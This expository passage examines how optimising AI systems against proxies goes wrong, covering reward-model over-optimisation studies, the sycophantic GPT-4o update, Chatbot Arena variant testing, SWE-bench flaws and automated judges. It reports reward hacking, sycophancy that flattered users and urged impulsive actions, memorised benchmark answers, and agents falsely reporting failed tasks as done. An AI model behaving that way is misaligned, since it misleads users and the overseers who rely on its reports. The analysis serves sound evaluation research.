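Developers commonly use approval scores in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the chatbot. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the chatbot over many rounds so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

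The method works well up to a point. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to a 175-billion-parameter model that was not. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.

Researchers measure how far either method has moved a chatbot from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If q is the probability that the original chatbot gives a particular answer and p is the probability now, then

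KL = sum over all answers of p × ln(p / q)

For example, if a chatbot now always gives an answer that it used to give one time in 100, the KL divergence for that prompt is ln 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep the chatbot close to its starting point, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

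### An experiment with a model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this process goes too far. Using people would have required a huge number of ratings, so they used a fixed reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then tracked the gold score as they optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies.

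The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d defined as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold curves well:

best-of-n selection: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α governs the early gains, and β governs how fast they erode. Both are estimated from the data and differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, and the second can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the first using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it up to n = 60,000.

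The peaks follow from setting the slope of each curve to zero. For best-of-n selection the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at

d = α / 2β

where it equals α²/4β. The whole gain is gone at d = α/β, twice as far from the start. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

and its height is β times that distance. The gain is gone at exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

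With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n selection peaks at d = 2, one standard deviation above its starting level. Reaching d = 2 means picking the best of about 147 answers. Losing all of that gain would require picking the best of about 24 million, which is hard to do in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each round starts from the model that the last one produced.

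### More data and larger reward models

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and a smaller β. In the best-of-n formula, halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. The peak for reinforcement learning is more sensitive because its distance grows exponentially with α/β. Raising α/β from 2 to 3 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 7.4.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not improve it. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation, probably because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, because the gold score at any given KL divergence was no higher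 with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They relate the two constants to the mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished. They attribute the shortfall in the early gains to noise, which is the regressional variant. Noise of the kind in the regression formula can't make the gold score fall, and they attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, so the reward model learns to reward length, and the chatbot then writes answers far longer than any in those data.

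If that is right, fresh ratings of the new answers should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add βd ln k to the final gold score if the constants stay the same. Going from one round to two would therefore add as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

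The experiment's main limitation is that the judge was a model. The experiment measured how closely a proxy matched the judge it learned from, but not whether a judge's ratings reflect what people need. Raters can prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The proxy and gold models were also of the same type and may have shared some errors, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they would be with people.

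### Tests on newer models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train a chatbot on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found over-optimisation even when rewards were based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

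Gao and colleagues had not found a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the most systematic recent test of that effect. The researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest gold score each could reach by selecting among up to 8,192 answers.

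They derived the expected pattern first. If gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain over the starting model can't exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A small K leaves little room to select better answers, and a small M leaves the developer unable to tell which answers are better. There is no point in letting K grow much beyond the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

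The measured peaks grew with √(ln M), as predicted. For the smallest proxy, this relationship explained 99.2% of the variation, while growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%. Growth with ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than the finding of sharply diminishing returns. If the √(ln M) curve continued beyond the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, going from 300,000 comparisons to 150 million would raise the peak only about three-quarters as much as going from 600 to 300,000.

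The pattern roughly held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. But they too used a model as the judge, and they leave testing with human preferences to future work.

### When the errors turn harmful

Selecting answers with a flawed proxy doesn't always make the chosen answers worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. The model still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the ones with the highest scores does no harm. More generally, the result depends on how often very large errors occur and which answers they affect.

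El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a proxy as the goal plus an error and look at options whose proxy score is above some threshold. They then raise the threshold without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to errors that depend on the goal, and distinguish four possible results:

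| Case | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the expected goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the expected goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

Which case applies depends largely on the tails of the distributions. Values quickly become almost impossible as they get more extreme in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, but extreme values do occasionally occur in a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of wealth.

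Suppose an option's proxy score of 10 is the sum of its goal value and an error, which are independent and each usually within a few points of zero. If both are normally distributed with the same variance, the most likely explanation is a goal value of 5 and an error of 5, because two fairly large values are more probable than one very large value. If the error is heavy-tailed, the most likely explanation is an error close to 10 and an ordinary goal value. Raising the score threshold then mostly selects for larger errors.

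The effect is benign when the goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, even if the two are correlated. Earlier work found the weak effect when the goal is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large heavy-tailed errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and the effect is strong. Unexpectedly, the goal in this example falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter.

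Their light-tailed result covers only the jointly normal case, in which the expected goal is a linear function of the proxy score. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured rise and then fall, so they must come from some other relationship between error and goal. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors, because some chatbots can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. They also found that the errors of the reward models they examined were consistent with light tails, which is reassuring about this worst case but doesn't rule out the rise and fall.

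El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate how selective one can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% of options may be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995, and best-of-1,000 selection is stricter still, keeping only the top 0.1%.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. Gao and colleagues did predict their curve well beyond their first data, which counts against the broadest form of this claim, but they could do so only because they had a gold score to fit it to. A company training a chatbot for the public has no such score and must detect the decline another way.

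### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this difficulty with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

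OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

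Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour generally showed good results. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

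The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the error because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, just as the hospital software looked fair when checked against cost. The standard tests did not depend on users' approval, but OpenAI concluded that they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. The only warning in OpenAI's account of the launch came from the testers' vague impressions.

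Users rate an answer within seconds, but bad advice may do its damage weeks later. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. American job centres had a similar problem when they recorded whether trainees had work on the day they left.

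OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try certain models early in return for direct feedback. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. This last change lets qualitative judgement overrule a metric, which is a different remedy from finding a better metric.

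OpenAI's account is candid, but the company published no figures on how sycophantic the model became and called its explanation an early assessment. Because OpenAI released several changes at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the problem the thumbs-up signal caused.

### Choosing the best of 27 variants

Approval ratings also determine how chatbots rank. Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, lets anyone enter a prompt and vote on answers from two unnamed models. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a rating for each model. A high position brings publicity, so developers have a strong reason to seek one.

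*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million of these contests and found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and could then publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

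Private testing can raise a rating even if all the variants are equally good. Each variant's measured rating is its true rating plus a random error that depends on which users happened to vote. Let s be the standard error, the typical size of that random error. Any one variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 2s above its true rating. The chance that at least one of 27 does so is

1 − 0.9772^27 ≈ 46%

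If a company tests 27 equally good variants and reports only the best score, that score will overstate the variant's quality by about two standard errors on average, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed. The first few variants produce most of this advantage, which averages 0.56 standard errors for two variants, 1.5 for ten, and 2.25 for 50.

The size of this effect in points depends on the number of votes. For a model with evenly matched opponents, s is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 6 points after 3,000 votes. The highest-rated of 27 equally good variants would then be rated about 13 points too high.

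### The dispute over the size of the effect

Singh and colleagues suggested much larger gains. They report in one passage that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that 20 variants raised it by about 50. These figures are inconsistent, since more variants should give a larger gain. The leaderboard's operator, Arena, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between models. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The rough calculation above gives 14 points for that case, so luck alone could plausibly explain Arena's figure.

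Singh and colleagues also ran a real test by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can choose which score to publish can use noise to get a higher published score. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

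When the variants' true ratings differ, part of the gain is real. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 12 points and the standard error is 6, the best of 27 variants will appear about 27 points above the average, and only about a fifth of that lead will be luck. The Decoder reported that Arena's operators made a version of this argument in their first response, saying that if testing helps developers to suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing".

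This defence assumes that votes measure quality. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts. The extra data brought limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the leaderboard.

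The two sides also disagreed about access. Singh and colleagues wrote that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants. Arena said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many models as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Even with equal access, a large company would usually have more variants to submit than a university laboratory.

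### The rules after the dispute

Arena promised in its reply that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received another 2,000 votes. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated 8 September and issued under the operator's earlier name, any score based on pre-release votes is preliminary until enough new votes arrive, however many variants the developer tested. The policy also provides for a public list of retired models.

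New votes reduce the effect of luck on a model's score, because new voters don't repeat the errors of earlier ones. If a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and gains 9,000 after release, its combined score keeps only about a quarter of the original bias. Discarding the early votes would remove that bias completely.

Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish the score of every variant and to cap the number that a company could test at once, perhaps at three. The September rules included neither measure. Developers could still test several variants and withdraw any of them, and a later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows multiple variants.

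New votes also can't correct for a model that has learned to please voters. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in the Arena was not the one it released to the public. The Arena's operators said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the public version to the site and tightened their rules. But if Meta had released the customised model, more votes would only have measured its appeal to voters more precisely.

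Arena has since begun to rate AI agents on signals other than votes, including how reliably they run commands on a computer. This is closer to measuring whether the work gets done, but the original rules for spotting failed commands counted some correct tests as failures and missed some real errors, according to an October 2026 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. An AI judge now decides which commands failed.

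## SWE-bench: passing the tests and being fit to merge

Developers of coding agents can evaluate a model without human judgment, because a computer can run the model's code and check the result. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, became the standard benchmark of this kind after its release in August 2024. A model's score is the share of problems for which its code passes automated tests. Passing the tests is an output, while the outcome a software project's owners want is a change they are willing to merge and maintain.

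### From a bug report to a score

Each problem starts from an issue, a public report of a bug or missing feature, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A developer has already fixed it in a pull request that came with its own tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. The model is given the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, or set of edits. A program then runs two sets of tests hidden from the model. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other passes on the old code and should still pass, which catches patches that break something else. The model solves the problem only if every test passes.

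In one problem, the web framework Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The human fix changed the end of a search pattern in two places.

OpenAI built the Verified set with software engineers, who reviewed 1,699 problems from the original 2023 benchmark and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. Three engineers checked each problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history so that a model cannot look up the human fix (*SWE-bench Verified*).

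An issue in a real project is resolved only when a maintainer, one of the developers who control the project's code, merges a patch for it. Besides whether a patch works, maintainers care whether its code is readable and follows the project's conventions, which the SWE-bench tests do not check. A score of 60% therefore does not mean that a model can resolve 60% of the issues in real projects.

### Asking the maintainers

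METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this reading in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judging from the published counts, 265 of the patches appear to have passed the tests, and the other 31 appear to have failed and been used for a separate check.

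The maintainers reviewed the patches in private copies of their projects, restored to their state when the issue arose. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. The maintainers could not run the automatic checks that normally accompany a review, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the AI patches easier to accept.

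Two maintainers may disagree about the same patch, so a rejection does not always mean that the patch is bad. To measure this noise, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one. For a model with 34% of its patches accepted:

adjusted rate = 34% / 68% = 50%

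The test scores need no such adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

After the adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). METR's counts imply that the average model passed the tests on roughly 56% of problems and that maintainers would have accepted its patch on about 21%, or a little over 30% after the adjustment. About half of the patches that passed the tests would therefore not be merged, even allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

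The human baseline is the least certain number in this calculation. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Over that range the gap runs from about 18 to about 30 points, so there is a real gap, but its size is uncertain. Maintainers may also have recognised some human patches that their projects had already merged, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse.

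METR got much the same result with a more lenient criterion. The maintainers had estimated how far each patch had progressed towards being mergeable, and METR counted a patch as a success if it was more than 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human patches met this criterion, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

### Why the maintainers said no

The mildest reason for rejection was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other patches broke code elsewhere in the project. The most serious failures were patches that did not properly fix the issue, even though they had passed tests written to check that.

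The mix of failures varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its test-passing patches to be functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 had an acceptance rate only slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its patches now passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. Yet their test results were almost the same, with 63 of Sonnet 4.5's patches passing and 61 of GPT-5's. This is distortion, so running the tests more often would not have revealed the difference in quality.

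The evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance is growing is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but with a standard error of 5.5 points, the difference is significant only at the 10% level. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

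METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise a pull request after review. METR also expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The study used only one benchmark and one simple way of running the models. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several generations have followed.

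A smaller study suggests how much work the rejected patches would have needed. In METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from a trial of whether AI tools speed developers up. It passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff, not maintainers, then reviewed 15 patches and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the human-written tests, but none of those four included adequate tests of its own. The reviewers estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes to finish a patch that had passed, while the human developers took an average of 1.3 hours to do a whole task. A patch that no maintainer would merge may therefore still save time if somebody is available to finish it.

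### Tests that reject correct patches

The benchmark can also mark good work as wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required an implementation detail that a correct patch need not share. One problem was to make Pylint, a code analysis tool, use type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a working fix with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. The human pull request behind one problem in SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three issues. The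 tests covered all three, but the description given to the model covered only one. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

Second, OpenAI found that models had seen some of the problems in training. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later Django release. The audit doesn't estimate how many points this exposure adds to a score.

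Flawed problems could have a large effect on recent scores. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, so a model that solved every fair problem and no flawed one would score about 84%. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, reports that Claude Fable 5 led one public leaderboard in June 2026 with 95.0%, or about 475 problems. Even if all 25 of its failures were on flawed problems, it passed about 57 other flawed ones. It may have inferred the unstated requirements from the surrounding code or learned them in training, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

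OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the choice, since Anthropic's models had led on Verified for most of the benchmark's history. However, it published examples that others can check, and its own model was among those that had been exposed to the answers. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%, now labels it "Flawed".

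The successor, SWE-bench Pro, has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed that 200 were broken, while a separate panel of engineers, five for each task, confirmed 249. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, five months after making it.

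Many of the faults were familiar, such as overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions. The audit also found tests that checked too little, so a model could pass with an unfinished fix. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

### Errors in opposite directions

Overly strict tests make a SWE-bench score too low because they reject patches that work. Tests that check too little make it too high, as does a model's exposure to the problems during training. Even perfect tests of function would overstate how many patches are fit to merge, because they ignore code quality. The same score can therefore be too low as a measure of ability, which was OpenAI's main concern, and too high as a measure of usefulness, which was METR's.

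If ten good patches fail the tests and ten bad ones pass, these errors cancel out in the total score, but 20 of the individual results are wrong. A developer who trains a model on those results rewards the ten bad patches.

The audits also bear on METR's result, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. If the tests had wrongly failed many good patches, METR's acceptance rates would be too low and its gap too wide. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But METR did not choose those patches at random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

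If METR's 95 problems are typical, the audit implies that about 16 are flawed. The average model failed the tests on about 42. Suppose those 42 included all 16 flawed problems, and that the model's patches for those 16 actually worked. If maintainers accepted these patches as often as they accepted the model's test-passing patches, METR's gap would shrink from 24 points to about 15. If they accepted them as often as the human patches, it would shrink to about 8. Both figures probably understate the gap, because a flawed test can also reject a bad patch. The examples OpenAI published come from other projects, so the three projects METR studied may also have better tests than average.

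METR's assumption may therefore exaggerate the gap, but the gap would probably exist without it. One of METR's comparisons does not depend on the assumption. Among patches that had passed the tests, the maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the models' patches, compared with 68% of the human ones.

### Would a client accept the work?

Some newer benchmarks replace tests with a judgement closer to the one a customer would make. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, mostly through freelance websites. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, games and product designs. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633.

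An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Three people then compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The researchers had tried scoring against detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy a checklist and still fall below a professional standard. The headline figure is the share of projects on which the AI's work is acceptable and at least as good as the human's.

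| Published | Model | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November figures are Anthropic's, but they deserve more caution because they come second-hand from *The Looming Labor Cliff*, by the analyst Hinchcliffe (2026). The rise is not entirely due to better models. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised each draft until it accepted the draft or the budget ran out.

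Grading this way takes about 137 hours of reviewers' time per model, because each of the 240 projects needs three verdicts and a reviewer takes 11.4 minutes on average to reach one. The Center also allowed up to $150 per project to run Fable 5. If every attempt had used the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $950, which is more than the professionals charged on average. The true figure is lower, because the Center set the budget so that relatively few projects would reach it. But a real client would also have to pay someone to find the one acceptable piece of work in every six.

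The percentage of projects completed also doesn't measure their value. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in the first round, but those it completed were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time. Two reviewers who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything, so the high agreement rate is limited evidence that the reviews were reliable. The researchers also audited every piece of work that reviewers had marked as a success, which is a better safeguard. They expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

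The reviewers are also only standing in for clients. They have about 20 minutes, do not pay for the work, and never find out whether the advertisement sold anything. Mazeika and colleagues left out some of the projects whose outcomes are hardest to judge, including work that takes time to assess, such as improving a website's position in search results, and jobs that involve dealing with a client or working in a team.

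### The choice of tasks

OpenAI's GDPval also relies on human judgement. Experts in various occupations write the tasks, and trained reviewers assess each answer as a whole. In autumn 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects, while Mazeika and colleagues described models as close to human parity on GDPval. People graded the work in both benchmarks against professional standards, so the difference must come largely from the tasks. GDPval consists of work common to many professions, such as writing, searching the web and administration, which suits current models better than animation or architecture.

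Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks and a third called APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, and someone has already decided what needs doing and gathered the files.

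Epoch AI has tried to include that missing part by testing models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research, and judging them by the standards it sets for employees. The agents have to gather the context themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the criteria on average. But a report that meets two-thirds of the criteria may still be unusable, just as a patch with sound logic and no documentation may be unfit to merge.

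A later round included Claude Fable 5.2, the model credited with 41.3% of the freelance projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees. The tasks come from a single small organisation, so this result may not hold elsewhere, but it shows how much an "outcome-graded" score depends on who is judging and what they expect.

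### Automated judges that pass too much

Because human review is slow, developers want AI models to judge the work instead. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects. It opened the files in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the work. The Center adjusted one threshold until the judge's pass rate for four older models was about the same as the human reviewers' rate of 3.3%. It then used the judge to evaluate two newer models.

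| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.90), so it is useful for tracking relative progress, but its absolute scores were two to three times too high. This resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, since the Center had set the threshold using work that was nearly always bad and then applied it to work that was better and harder to assess.

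A modest rate of false passes can cause an error of this size when success is rare. People accepted 20 of Opus 4.8's 240 projects. The judge accepted 45, so people had rejected at least 25 of the projects that a buyer would have received as "accepted". Wrongly passing 25 of the 220 rejected projects, or about 11%, was enough to more than double the score.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can miss bad work. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The picture looked good, but the agent had made it with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge would have to open and examine the 3D file to discover this, and today's models are still weak at operating such software. The Center notes a similar limitation in GDPval's automated grader, which agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the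 experts agree with each other.

Checking a judge against known results may reduce the problem. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service agents in a simulator that records whether each task succeeded. An agent may politely report that it has changed a booking when the change has failed, and a judge that reads the conversation may count the task as a success. A general-purpose judging prompt passed 17.3% of the failed runs. Software then repeatedly rewrote the judge's criteria to match the recorded results on a training set, which cut the share to 11.5% on new tasks. But the experiment used a small model, the difference came from three runs, and the two judges' overall agreement with the true results did not differ significantly.

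## Counting tokens, commits and pull requests in software firms

Software companies give their developers AI tools in the hope of getting more software that people use. Managers can count several things along the way, from tokens to users. The company pays for AI by the token, a piece of text about four characters long, and the AI writes lines of code. Developers save related edits together as a commit, then submit one or more commits for review in a pull request. They occasionally package a project as a release, and people use some of these releases. The choice of what to count matters because AI has so far raised the early counts far more than the late ones.

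### Ranking staff by tokens

Tokens are an input, so ranking developers by how many they use rewards unnecessary use. Ranking snowplough depots by the salt they use would similarly reward crews for spreading it on dry roads. At least two large companies ranked developers by tokens in 2026.

At Meta, an employee built a dashboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 staff and gave the heaviest token users titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). Staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. At $5 per million tokens, the top user's tokens would have cost more than $1.4 million. Some employees kept AI agents running for hours to raise their totals.

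The site closed in April, two days after a news report about it. According to its closing message, it closed because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta said that the employee had closed it without the company asking. There was no mention of padding in either explanation. Meta also had an official token-use dashboard for software engineers.

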